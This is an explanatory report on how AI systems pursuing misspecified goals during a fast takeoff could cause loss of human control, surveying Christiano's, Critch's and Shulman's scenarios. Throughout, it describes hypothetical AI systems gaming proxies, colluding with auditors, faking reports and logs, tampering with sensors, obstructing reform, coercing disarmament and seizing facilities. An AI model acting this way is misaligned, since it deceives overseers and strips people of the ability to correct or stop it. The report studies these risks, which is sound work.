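# Loss of Control When AI Systems Pursue the Wrong Goal During a Fast Takeoff

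## The scenario and the terms it uses

Loss of control, in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), means that people can no longer steer, correct or stop important AI systems. In one possible scenario, developers make an ordinary mistake and train AI systems towards a goal that only approximates what people want. The approximation works well enough while the systems are weak, and people come to rely on them. Then, within months, the systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The difference between the goal and what people want, which had been small or invisible, now shapes events on a large scale. By the time people understand the error, they can no longer correct the systems or switch them off.

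No such loss of control has happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that experts prepare for policymakers, traces the worry about machines escaping control back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Some experts today think the result could plausibly be as severe as human extinction. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

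The scenario amounts to a chain of four claims:

1. The goal is wrong: training rewards the systems for something other than what their designers want.
2. Capability grows fast: the systems go from about human level to far beyond it in months or less.
3. Correction comes too late: people do not get a working fix into place while they still have the power to impose one.
4. The harm is permanent: no later effort, however expensive, restores what people lost.

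All four have to hold. If a system with a wrong goal improves slowly, there may be years to correct it. A wrong goal also doesn't by itself mean that control has been lost. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system which robustly pursues its developers' objectives will stay controllable, but that developers might also control a misaligned system with other safeguards.

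The third claim compares the correction lag with the time left before the point of no return. The correction lag is the time from when a fault first appears to when a working fix is in place everywhere it matters. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control. Suppose a fault first appears in March, and people need until September to notice it, agree on its cause, build a fix and install it on every copy of the system that matters. If the point of no return falls in July, the fix is too late even though it works. Faster growth in capability makes the point of no return come earlier without necessarily lengthening the lag. A warning shot, meaning a limited accident that shows people a danger while they can still act, helps because people start working on a fix sooner.

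### Wrong goals and proxies

Designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For example, a city wants less crime but can count only reported crime. New York's police department built a data system, CompStat, to track crime and hold officers accountable for the figures. FlowingData's *The Crime Machine* (2018), quoting the podcast *Reply All*, says some chiefs responded by refusing to take reports from victims, writing down something other than what had happened, or throwing the paperwork away. They could do this because they kept the same crime figures they were held accountable for.

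That is a journalist's account of some commanders, but researchers have studied the problem more systematically. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse built a model in which monitoring officials by numbers leads even public-spirited ones to do work that does not serve the public. She also faced a difficulty that arises with AI. A researcher looking for manipulation sees only the altered data, in which a falsified improvement looks like a real one. To get around this, she used the fact that American police departments can reclassify rapes as "unfounded", concluding that no crime occurred, but cannot do this with other violent crimes.

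A proxy can also mislead when it is measured honestly, because it can leave out part of what matters. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* notes that reported crime is a limited measure partly because controlling crime is only one part of the police's job, and because residents often care more about problems other than serious crime.

Suppose an AI system runs the police department, and its training rewards it for reducing reported crime. The training rewards preventing a burglary as much as suppressing the report of one, so it favours whichever is easier for the system. A training objective that rewards something other than what its designers want is called a misspecified objective, or a wrong goal.

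If the system then pursues the objective faithfully, the failure is called outer misalignment, meaning that the fault lies in the training objective itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. A system can pursue a wrong goal without misunderstanding what people want. A highly capable system might know that the city wants less crime and still act to lower the count, because training taught it to pursue the count.

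Inner misalignment means that the system ends up with a goal different from the one it was trained on. In another experiment from the same survey, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that sat in the same place in every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Rewarding the agent for collecting the coin was reasonable, but the agent had learned something else that earned the same reward. A better objective directly addresses outer misalignment, but this agent already had a good objective and needed more varied training.

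Reward hacking describes a system's behaviour and is compatible with either diagnosis. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on a training or test measure without doing the intended task, like a police chief who lowers the recorded crime rate by throwing away crime reports.

### What "fast" means

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Its starting point is unclear because AI is likely to overtake people in some domains well before others. More seriously, writers who argue over "fast" and "slow" takeoff are often measuring different things.

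In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories reflect what people could do in response. Governments could react and engineers could test each stage during a takeoff that lasted decades, but not during one that lasted hours.

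In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), proposed an economic test for whether a takeoff is slow or fast. It is slow if the economy goes through a stage of very rapid growth before growth becomes explosive. Specifically, world output must double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. At 3 per cent, which is closer to the usual rate, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be a sharp acceleration.

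AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past world output and found only two apparent cases of growth too fast to count as slow takeoff, both before 3000 BC. In the better documented case, output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. Estimates for such early periods are rough, and farming economies may be a poor guide to AI. An economic test could also detect a takeoff too late, because AI capability might grow rapidly inside a few laboratories, and the point of no return might pass, before measured output changed.

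Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, who classified the main published scenarios in 2021, define a fast scenario by a "sudden jump" in capability, much faster than an extrapolation of past progress would suggest. This measures departure from a trend, and the trend itself can be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how steep a gradual rise can be with the face of Mount Everest, where every spot is only slightly higher than the one beside it but nobody would want to ski down. The post discusses Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, which followed the sort of course some people had been calling slow. It had AI going from a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

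Some disputes about takeoff speed are actually about whether one system pulls far ahead of the rest. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing uses of the term, gives the example of the economist Robin Hanson, whose view is called "slow" although he has argued that machine intelligence could double the economy within months. Hanson rejects the scenario described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which a single system quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it. He expects many projects to advance more or less together.

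These writers would label an eight-month takeoff differently. Bostrom would call it moderate. Christiano would call it fast or slow depending on how the economy had grown beforehand, and Clarke and Martin would call it a sudden jump only if earlier progress gave no reason to expect it.

In this report, a fast takeoff is one that takes months or less, too short for institutions to respond at their usual pace. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use the same threshold, with fast scenarios lasting "months, weeks, or days". The definition uses clock time because the third claim in the chain is a comparison between the length of the takeoff and the time people need to find and repair a fault. A software intelligence explosion is one mechanism that might produce such a takeoff. AI improves AI software, the improved software does the next round of research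 faster, and progress accelerates without more hardware.

### Degrees and kinds of lost control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can get control back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (cited in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The European wording also covers temporary losses, such as a company losing control of a model for a few days. This is a reason to treat the permanence of the harm as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

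Loss of control can also be passive or active. It is passive when people hand decisions over to AI systems and stop meaningfully overseeing them because the systems are convenient, trusted, or too complicated to follow. In active loss of control, the systems work against oversight, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report* deals mainly with the active kind and covers the passive kind only in a footnote.

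A wrong goal can turn a passive loss of control into an active one. A city that lets an AI system run its police because reported crime keeps falling has given up control passively. If officials later try to change the system's objective, and it obstructs them because the new objective would lead to more reported crime, the loss has become active. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate catastrophic risks, but in a fast takeoff a gradual handover could take only a few months.

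People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature rarely defines the control that people are supposed to lose. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people lose some control if AI systems disrupt food supplies badly enough, whether or not the systems command anything. The definition is broad, and they accept that it means AI far below superhuman ability can already cause some loss of control. It also shows why a wrong goal matters even when the system pursuing it does not aim to rule anyone.

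For severity, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, offer a scale. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature along two axes: how many people an event affects and how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Having no direct measure of either, they used economic damage as a stand-in for both. They distinguish three degrees:

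- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events, and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and as lasting as an event can be, with human extinction as the model case.

This catastrophe lies at the strict end of the scale. If the same wrong goal were corrected sooner, the result might be only bounded loss or deviation. The scale doesn't fit well with an outcome where people survive, even comfortably, but have no further say over their future. Stix and colleagues left this outcome, human disempowerment, out of their review as too uncertain, but several of the best-known scenarios end this way.

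### The published scenarios

Clarke and Martin found that three variables were enough to tell the main scenarios apart: whether capability jumps suddenly, whether one AI system or many end up in charge, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Three of the scenarios come from Christiano, two from Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, and one from Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes on AI forecasting. In the oldest scenario, "brain in a box", the one most readers remember from Bostrom's book, a single system becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise much like today's. It appears twice in the table because it has an outer and an inner version. The last column marks the two scenarios in which AI faithfully pursues the wrong goal during a fast takeoff.

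| Scenario | Growth in capability | Systems in charge | Misalignment | Matches the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, outer version | Sudden jump | One | Outer | Yes |
| Brain in a box, inner version | Sudden jump | One | Inner | No |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Sudden jump | Many | Outer | Yes |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Incremental | Many | Outer | No |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Incremental | Many | Outer | No |
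| Production web (Critch) | Incremental | Many | Outer | No |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Incremental | Many | Inner | No |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Incremental | One | Either | No |

In the flash economy scenario, several AI systems become superintelligent over months and divide the world's production among themselves. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff.

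The "No" rows are also relevant to a fast takeoff. "Incremental" means that capability follows its trend, and if the trend were steep enough, the same events could happen within months. Clarke and Martin describe the production web as a slower flash economy.

Clarke and Martin also treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree, which affects how much notice people get. Systems that must satisfy a wide range of human judgements and measurements have to keep the world looking good for a long time, and can escape control only once they can deceive all those checks at once. Systems that simply maximise output can start using up things people need, such as drinking water, as soon as nobody can stop them. A cruder goal therefore brings an earlier point of no return, but they also expect more warning shots before it, because training on a crude goal penalises fewer of the possible accidents.

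The distinction between outer and inner misalignment may matter less once a single system has quickly become powerful. Clarke and Martin reason that in both versions of the "brain in a box" scenario, the system would seek influence and could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all opposition. The outcome for the people it defeated would probably be much the same whatever goal it pursued.

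Clarke and Martin call all of these outcomes "AI takeover". They apply the term to any future in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. This can happen through a deliberate takeover, in which AI systems plan to seize power from people and act on the plan, but it can also happen without one. In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, no system seizes power. People keep delegating decisions until little of consequence is left for them to decide, and nobody could name the day on which AI systems began making the most consequential ones.

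## The view that speed shortens a gradual failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a picture of AI catastrophe that Christiano found more realistic than the usual one, in which a single malicious system takes its makers by surprise. In the first of its two parts, companies and governments give AI systems goals that are slightly wrong. The systems pursue those goals well, and people gradually lose their influence over what happens. The second part is about systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano thinks a fast takeoff would make the first failure worse and change where it happens, but that the underlying problem would be the same.

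### How people lose their influence

A campaign can quickly and clearly measure whether it has persuaded Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, or model his behaviour and search for whatever will win his vote. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice should lead to a good outcome. Christiano draws the same contrast between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well, and between increasing their wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

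People already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals they can't. Machine learning widens this gap because it can be used to search a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. So institutions hand their work to AI systems along with a proxy for what they want, and for a time results improve on both the proxy and the real goal. For example, a company's profits rise because its products are better. Later the easy improvements run out, and more of the profit comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. The police raise the public's sense of security by hiding their own failures. An investor who tries to do good with the profits is surrounded by advisers who falsely assure them that they have succeeded.

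People notice some of this and fix it by improving the proxy or banning a particular abuse. For example, a city that learned its police were suppressing crime reports might survey victims. But Christiano expects society to become too complex for people to find and fix the failing proxies themselves. In his account, they then give that job to AI as well, and because they train it by trial and error on something they can measure, such as how few complaints follow a repair, the correction process also pursues the wrong goal.

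By then, large reforms also meet resistance. A serious reform would lower the scores that millions of AI systems are trying to raise, so they work against it. They need no common plan, since each system lobbies against rules that would cut its own company's profits. A country that slows down on its own falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people do get richer for a while, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, because the systems' behaviour looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

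Tobias Baumann, commenting on the essay, asked why powerful AI should make any of this worse. He argued that human organisations also chase what is easy to measure, that societies usually limit the harm to some degree, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have trouble with such goals. He was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works, and he thought that overcoming this weakness would in a real sense require solving alignment.

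Another commenter, Donald Hobson, took up the example of reported crime. A system that learns by trial and error might first make the crime report form longer, and people would quickly see what it was doing. They would catch and patch it many times before it found a method they did not notice, and each public failure would make the next customer more cautious. This is a good reason to expect warning shots when AI spreads slowly, but a weaker one in a fast takeoff, because there may not be time for many rounds of failure and repair before the systems can foresee which tricks people would catch.

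The last step also has a gap, because an economy's dependence on AI explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using AI with a bad goal. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, for example, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. Christiano has since written that he regards misaligned power-seeking as "the main way the problem is locked in". Bad measures can therefore explain how the harm starts, but whether it becomes permanent depends mostly on whether AI systems act to stop people from changing them.

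### The same failure inside a laboratory

Christiano gave fast takeoff only a few sentences in 2019. He called it a potential "key risk factor", though he was worried even if people had several years. In the gradual scenario, AI is in wide use before things go badly wrong, which becomes less likely the faster capability grows. With enough speed, he expected events to look more like the stereotypical AI catastrophe, with the same basic problems "occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". He did not work out the consequences, but moving the failure into a lab changes which proxies matter, who notices that they are failing, and who can intervene.

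Institutions across society choose many different proxies. An AI company relies on far fewer, such as scores on coding and research tasks, ratings from its staff and the results of safety tests. If AI systems are doing the company's research, they use these measures to decide how to design the next system, so one flawed measure can affect every later generation. The work of patching these measures also passes to AI systems sooner, because designing better tests is part of AI research.

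In a fast takeoff, fewer people are in a position to notice the failure. In the gradual story, millions of people live with the results, and Christiano expected many of them to have a vague sense that something had gone wrong. A laboratory has no crime victims who might notice that their reports had disappeared. Its staff see mainly test results and whatever their monitoring tools pick up. Test results are a poor substitute for the public's experience if the systems can tell that they are being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

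Voters and legislators can do little about a fault they have not heard of. But the company's managers could stop a training run without shutting down an economy that everyone depends on, and they would have fewer systems to understand. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) agreed with a questioner that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each.

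Managers can lose this advantage if somebody steals the system. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's argument that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. The laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

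A government might also step in, but an AI system working against it could obscure what was happening. Gibbs quotes Christiano's warning that ordinary people might be unable to tell whether they were seeing a problem caused by AI or the abuse of AI by a government or technology companies. In the 2019 story, similar doubts arise on their own over years in which life seems to be improving. In a fast takeoff, such doubts may have little time to develop on their own, but a system could create them deliberately.

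### From improving the world to controlling the sensors

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows the repairs in more detail. In the story, people keep making sensible repairs and still lose control. He did not offer it as his main forecast. Alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

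AI systems run the factories, manage investments and design new AI systems. People can no longer judge a factory design by looking at it, so they judge by results, and some of the results turn out to be false:

- A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and produces an excellent quarterly report that corresponds to no revenue.
- An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme.
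- In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the communications coming out of it and make everything look fine.

None of these is hard to fix. When someone later corrects an audit, the owners train the factory's system on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. They also audit the auditors, monitor their offices by camera, and check the city by satellite. The systems learn that the penalty for a fraud discovered next year outweighs the reward for a good report this quarter, so they stop committing frauds that people would discover.

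Penalising a system for bad behaviour can teach it different lessons, as Christiano explained in his 2023 talk. A system that receives a low reward for disabling a server might learn to leave servers alone, or to make sure that no person ever marks such an act as bad. Either policy avoids the penalty, and he thought it unclear which one training would produce. He described a range of ways to cheat an evaluator, including flattery, code written to fool simple tests, false logs and a compromised server. The most extreme is disempowering everyone who might later correct the score. He did not expect systems to move steadily along this range, because people catch and penalise the intermediate steps. Visible cheating might therefore stop for a while whether the systems had become honest or had only learned to avoid getting caught.

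In the 2021 story, people cannot tell which has happened. Most factories now make parts for other factories, and machines build and maintain the sensors. When people investigate a possible danger, some AI auditors always report no problem, while those trained to be more sceptical always report a problem but cannot explain it in terms people understand. At first, people can still shut everything down, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant.

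Eventually the AI systems take control of the sensors. They seize data centres, replace the training data with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who would interfere. Each system still has its original goal of finding plans that people will judge good in hindsight. While the systems were weaker, producing good results was usually the practical way to get good readings. Once they are capable enough to defeat all the checks together, controlling the readings is easier and more reliable.

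Christiano centred the story on about three years between a somewhat strange world and explosive change, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much faster takeoff would be much scarier and a slower one much less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problem. Speed also weakens the repair the story relies on. An audit that uncovers fraud a year later can still be used to correct a factory's training during a ten-year transition, but an eight-month takeoff would be over before the correction came.

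Clarke and Martin classify the scenarios, including both of Christiano's stories, and compare them by what they call a "sensory window". They picture the training objective as a large set of camera feeds, together with human feedback and figures such as unemployment, inflation and approval ratings. Training favours systems that make everything in this window look good. In the 2019 story the window is wide and detailed, so the world continues to look fairly good to people even as they lose influence. The window in the 2021 story is smaller and easier to manipulate. The window in Critch's production web is smaller still, and the systems there are rewarded for output, not for anyone's approval.

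The smaller the window, the less ability a system needs to take control unseen, so a cruder goal brings an earlier point of no return. The window also affects whether anyone survives. Clarke and Martin guess there is perhaps an even chance that the systems in the 2019 story would leave some people alone, since killing everyone would be hard to hide from so many measures. They think this is much less likely in the 2021 story, and they see extinction as the only likely outcome in the production web.

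Better measurement therefore gives people more time, but how much depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose an AI system needs three more doublings of capability to fool a good set of measures than to fool a poor one. The better measures then delay the point of no return by three years if capability doubles every year, but by only three months if it doubles every month. People might need most of those three months to agree that there is a problem.

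Clarke and Martin expect cruder goals to produce more warning shots, but this depends on companies deploying systems too weak to foresee that an accident would get them shut down. If the factory's system and the auditor's system both realised that someone would eventually uncover their fraud, both might wait, and people would get no warning. Competent repairs can also reduce the number of warnings. Successive patches may be enough to solve alignment, but if they aren't, they prevent the small accidents and postpone the failure until the systems are more powerful.

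### How long the middle stage lasts

In a comment on the 2019 essay, Carl Shulman, who also works on risks from AI, complained that Christiano's wording misled readers about how such scenarios end. A Vox article had presented the essay's first part as a scenario in which people become irrelevant without robot armies seizing control. But Shulman expected every army that mattered to be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would command a force that people could not defeat.

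Christiano thought that robot armies were not a short-term concern if specifying goals was the only problem. Developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having them act in ways they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine once things had gone badly wrong. Shulman reminded him that Christiano himself had described how a system trained this way could tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering pass through stages at which a weaker AI could spot the signs, so this protection would break down only late. Two years later, he ended his own story with that breakdown.

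He conceded that the first part of the essay was misleading about time. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before change became explosively fast, so the gradual phase "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year after things went wrong. He remarked that if somebody has built a shell of solar collectors around the sun by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He had written about the gradual phase because he thought it contained the last chances to prevent the disaster. The failure he describes is gradual in the sense that people lose control by degrees, which can happen within a takeoff that most people would call fast.

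Shulman doubted that such a middle stage could last. He argued that if AI is fairly well aligned, people will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they have already lost the power to undo such harms, they will go on to lose almost all control over the future. He could imagine one lasting mixture of human and AI control, in which AI takes over only some of several closely balanced centres of power. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control.

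Shulman's argument depends on whether people can recognise good alignment research when AI produces it. The commenter SoerenMind pointed out that somewhat aligned systems may also aim at the wrong thing when they do this research, so people could rely only on solutions they could check. If they could check those, supervising the systems would have been relatively easy in the first place. In alignment research, it is easy to measure whether a system passes the available tests, but hard to measure whether it is safe in situations that nobody can test. If AI systems improve only the test results, using them for the research repeats Christiano's original problem.

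Shulman gave a fuller defence on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He proposed improving AI in small steps and having systems without the latest change supervise the one that has it. If the early systems roughly shared people's aims, he expected this process to make them more stable quickly. He thought it would be harder to get systems with such aims in the first place. Without them, there would be a race between the people trying to understand and shape the systems' motives and the systems working towards a takeover when nobody was properly watching.

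In the second part of the interview, Shulman gave more weight to a possible middle stage, in which an AI might disagree with people about the future but be so averse to lying that it rejected most takeover plans. People could then get more useful alignment work out of it before it became dangerous. But he expected them to have only a "very, very short time window", because some safety properties may appear only at near-human ability, when the software intelligence explosion is already well under way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five.

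Christiano's expectations about timing have changed more. In December 2021 he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that he still expected by default that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared people in that world to someone very rich whose instructions to subordinates somehow never lead to anything. He thought the move from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete would take one to five years, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month.

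In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote in September that he now saw a meaningful risk of rapid acceleration leading to irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He attributed this risk to the automation of AI research, which he thought could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. By November he gave a one in three chance that, if nothing slowed progress, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He added, according to Patel, that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it.

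These warnings concern the laboratory case that Christiano passed over quickly in 2019, and the plan he now describes is close to Shulman's reply. Patel reports that Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he hopes AI systems will work out how to align a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, since he gives no single current approach better than even odds of working. Shulman had suggested making the explosion last longer. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would be worth losing a year or two to go through it in a few years instead of a few months.

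## The view that competing AI systems bring it about together

A laboratory that spent an extra year on the most dangerous stage, as Shulman proposed, would give its rivals a year to overtake it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) argued that such competition could cause people to lose control of the world and eventually go extinct, without any one company or AI system being responsible. "Multipolar" here means that many AI systems share power. In Critch's stories, each system does part of the damage, and stopping any one of them would not prevent it.

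### A process that outlasts its participants

A robust agent-agnostic process, in Critch's terms, keeps heading for the same result when disturbed, and the result hardly depends on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. Whoever is in front chooses the route, and several people may take a turn. Someone who wanted to keep one walker away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

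Critch thinks competition to produce works in much the same way. If software can do a job faster and more cheaply than people, firms that adopt it take business from firms that don't, and it makes little difference which firm adopts it first. Persuading one company to hold back mostly shifts its customers to another. He concludes that making individual AI systems safe is valuable but probably not enough, and that people also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

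He illustrates this with a story called the Production Web, which has several versions. In the first, companies buy software that advises their managers and then let it do the managers' jobs. Companies that don't automate this way fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another, until together they can run without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

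Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that it harms consumers, and even its board can't tell whether it is serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

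In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract the business and boom, so the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way. This shows that Critch's argument doesn't depend on a particular order of events, but it isn't evidence that competition leads to that ending, because an author can give three stories the same ending.

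### The flash economy

The fast version, which Critch calls a flash economy, takes less than two years. The name recalls the 2010 flash crash in US share prices. On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency. The currency will gain value if people use it a lot, so CoinMart also gives away software that can negotiate in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses that exist as software and carry out their contracts automatically. A DAO looks for companies that could profit from dealing with each other, brokers the deal by email and takes a cut.

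Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Each roughly aims to maximise production and exchange in its industry, though its real objective is whatever its training in successful business practice produced. The software is public, so a financial regulator could see all of this, but it would look like a few dozen small brokers with no victims and no obvious offence.

Most DAOs discover in their first week that better bargaining methods would earn them more, so they acquire computing power from human companies and experiment. By day 90, many can predict how companies and stock markets will behave and can infer private information. Many have also started their own AI research. One runs anonymous news sites that publish true facts about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs.

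By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, but most people haven't noticed. Critch expects only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers to see how much of the economy depends on automated bargaining. An agency that raised the alarm would struggle to say what the harm was, because the deals are voluntary, the leaks are true, and companies and their customers are enjoying free goods and services.

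Construction begins within the first six months. DAOs hire mining and construction companies to extract raw materials and build large, well-defended facilities. They also pay robotics firms to make machines, most of which the DAOs designed between days 90 and 120. Governments could see the building sites in satellite images, but in the story they don't coordinate in time. A government that acted alone might expect to lose the investment to its neighbours, as the stricter countries do in the slow version.

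During months 6 to 12, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of many large property companies. It starts giving away solar-powered houses, along with food from robotic farms. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, who work with robots to finish 10,000 houses a day, roughly the world's previous rate of urban construction. By the end of the year, more robots have raised the rate to 100,000 a day. House prices fall, so many homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

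By this point in Critch's scenario, everyone can see what is happening, and nearly everyone is pleased. The DAOs choose flattering news for people to read, and some religious leaders call the changes a miracle. Some officials are worried, but Critch points out that intervening is harder to justify than it would be in a pandemic, which visibly hurts people, because they would have to oppose free housing.

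At the start of year two, a news site reports that a DAO has persuaded every nuclear power to give up its nuclear weapons. The public celebrates. Some of the leaders agreed under threat from lethal drones. They understand the danger better than anyone, but they have good reason to keep quiet, and they are giving up weapons they might have used to resist.

Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more every day until its resources run out. Even if every factory closed after one day, a single factory would have nearly ten million descendants in the tenth generation. To avoid a war, the three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own. Over the following months, people become certain that the DAOs' goals are incompatible with human survival, but they depend on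 the DAOs for basic needs and can't stop the factories. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

The point of no return probably comes between the first defended facilities, around month six, and the disarmament deal at the end of the year. If government agencies have good evidence by day 150, that leaves one to seven months to agree on the danger, choose a remedy and enforce it wherever DAOs operate.

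### What the fast version depends on

First, the breakthrough has to spread. CoinMart gives its software away, so dozens of organisations start from about the same point. If CoinMart had kept the software secret, a single system might have pulled far ahead. An early enough leak would have the same effect as a free release.

Critch's story also requires governments to leave the DAOs mostly alone for about five months. He gives good reasons why many would, but nearly all the powerful ones would have to. During those months the DAOs still need human companies to supply computing power and build things for them. A large government might cut off some of that supply for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as unlicensed trading or suspected foreign interference. One commenter who greatly admired the essay thought it relied too heavily on efficiency, since big companies can remain inefficient for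 a long time and customers can turn against a supplier.

The hardest condition for the DAOs to meet is acquiring physical facilities that they can defend, because people can still switch off a system that runs on their computers and electricity. In Critch's story, the DAOs take about three months to go from designing machines to starting construction, and about six more to outbuild the world's construction industry. AI research could shorten the design work a great deal, but the DAOs would still have to ship ore and wait for concrete to set. Critch takes no position on exactly how fast this could happen.

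If the building took five years, the DAOs would need people's cooperation throughout. The story would then become the slow Production Web and need a different explanation of why nobody stops it. Martin compared the assumptions behind fast and slow scenarios in a follow-up to his work with Clarke. People have almost no time to respond in a fast scenario, but in a slow one they have years and keep deploying the systems even as the trouble becomes visible, so the pressure to continue has to be much stronger. He thought the Production Web needed more of this pressure than either of Christiano's slow stories. In the flash economy, by contrast, the faults might be fairly easy to correct if anyone had time.

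Martin found historical examples both of restraint and of its absence. The nuclear powers never came to use their bombs as ordinary weapons, but countries kept burning fossil fuels for decades after their governments had heard about global warming. Christiano imagined something in between in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he posted soon after Critch's essay and called similar in many ways. In his story, people readily adopt any safety measure that doesn't make their country less competitive.

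### Why would companies starve their owners?

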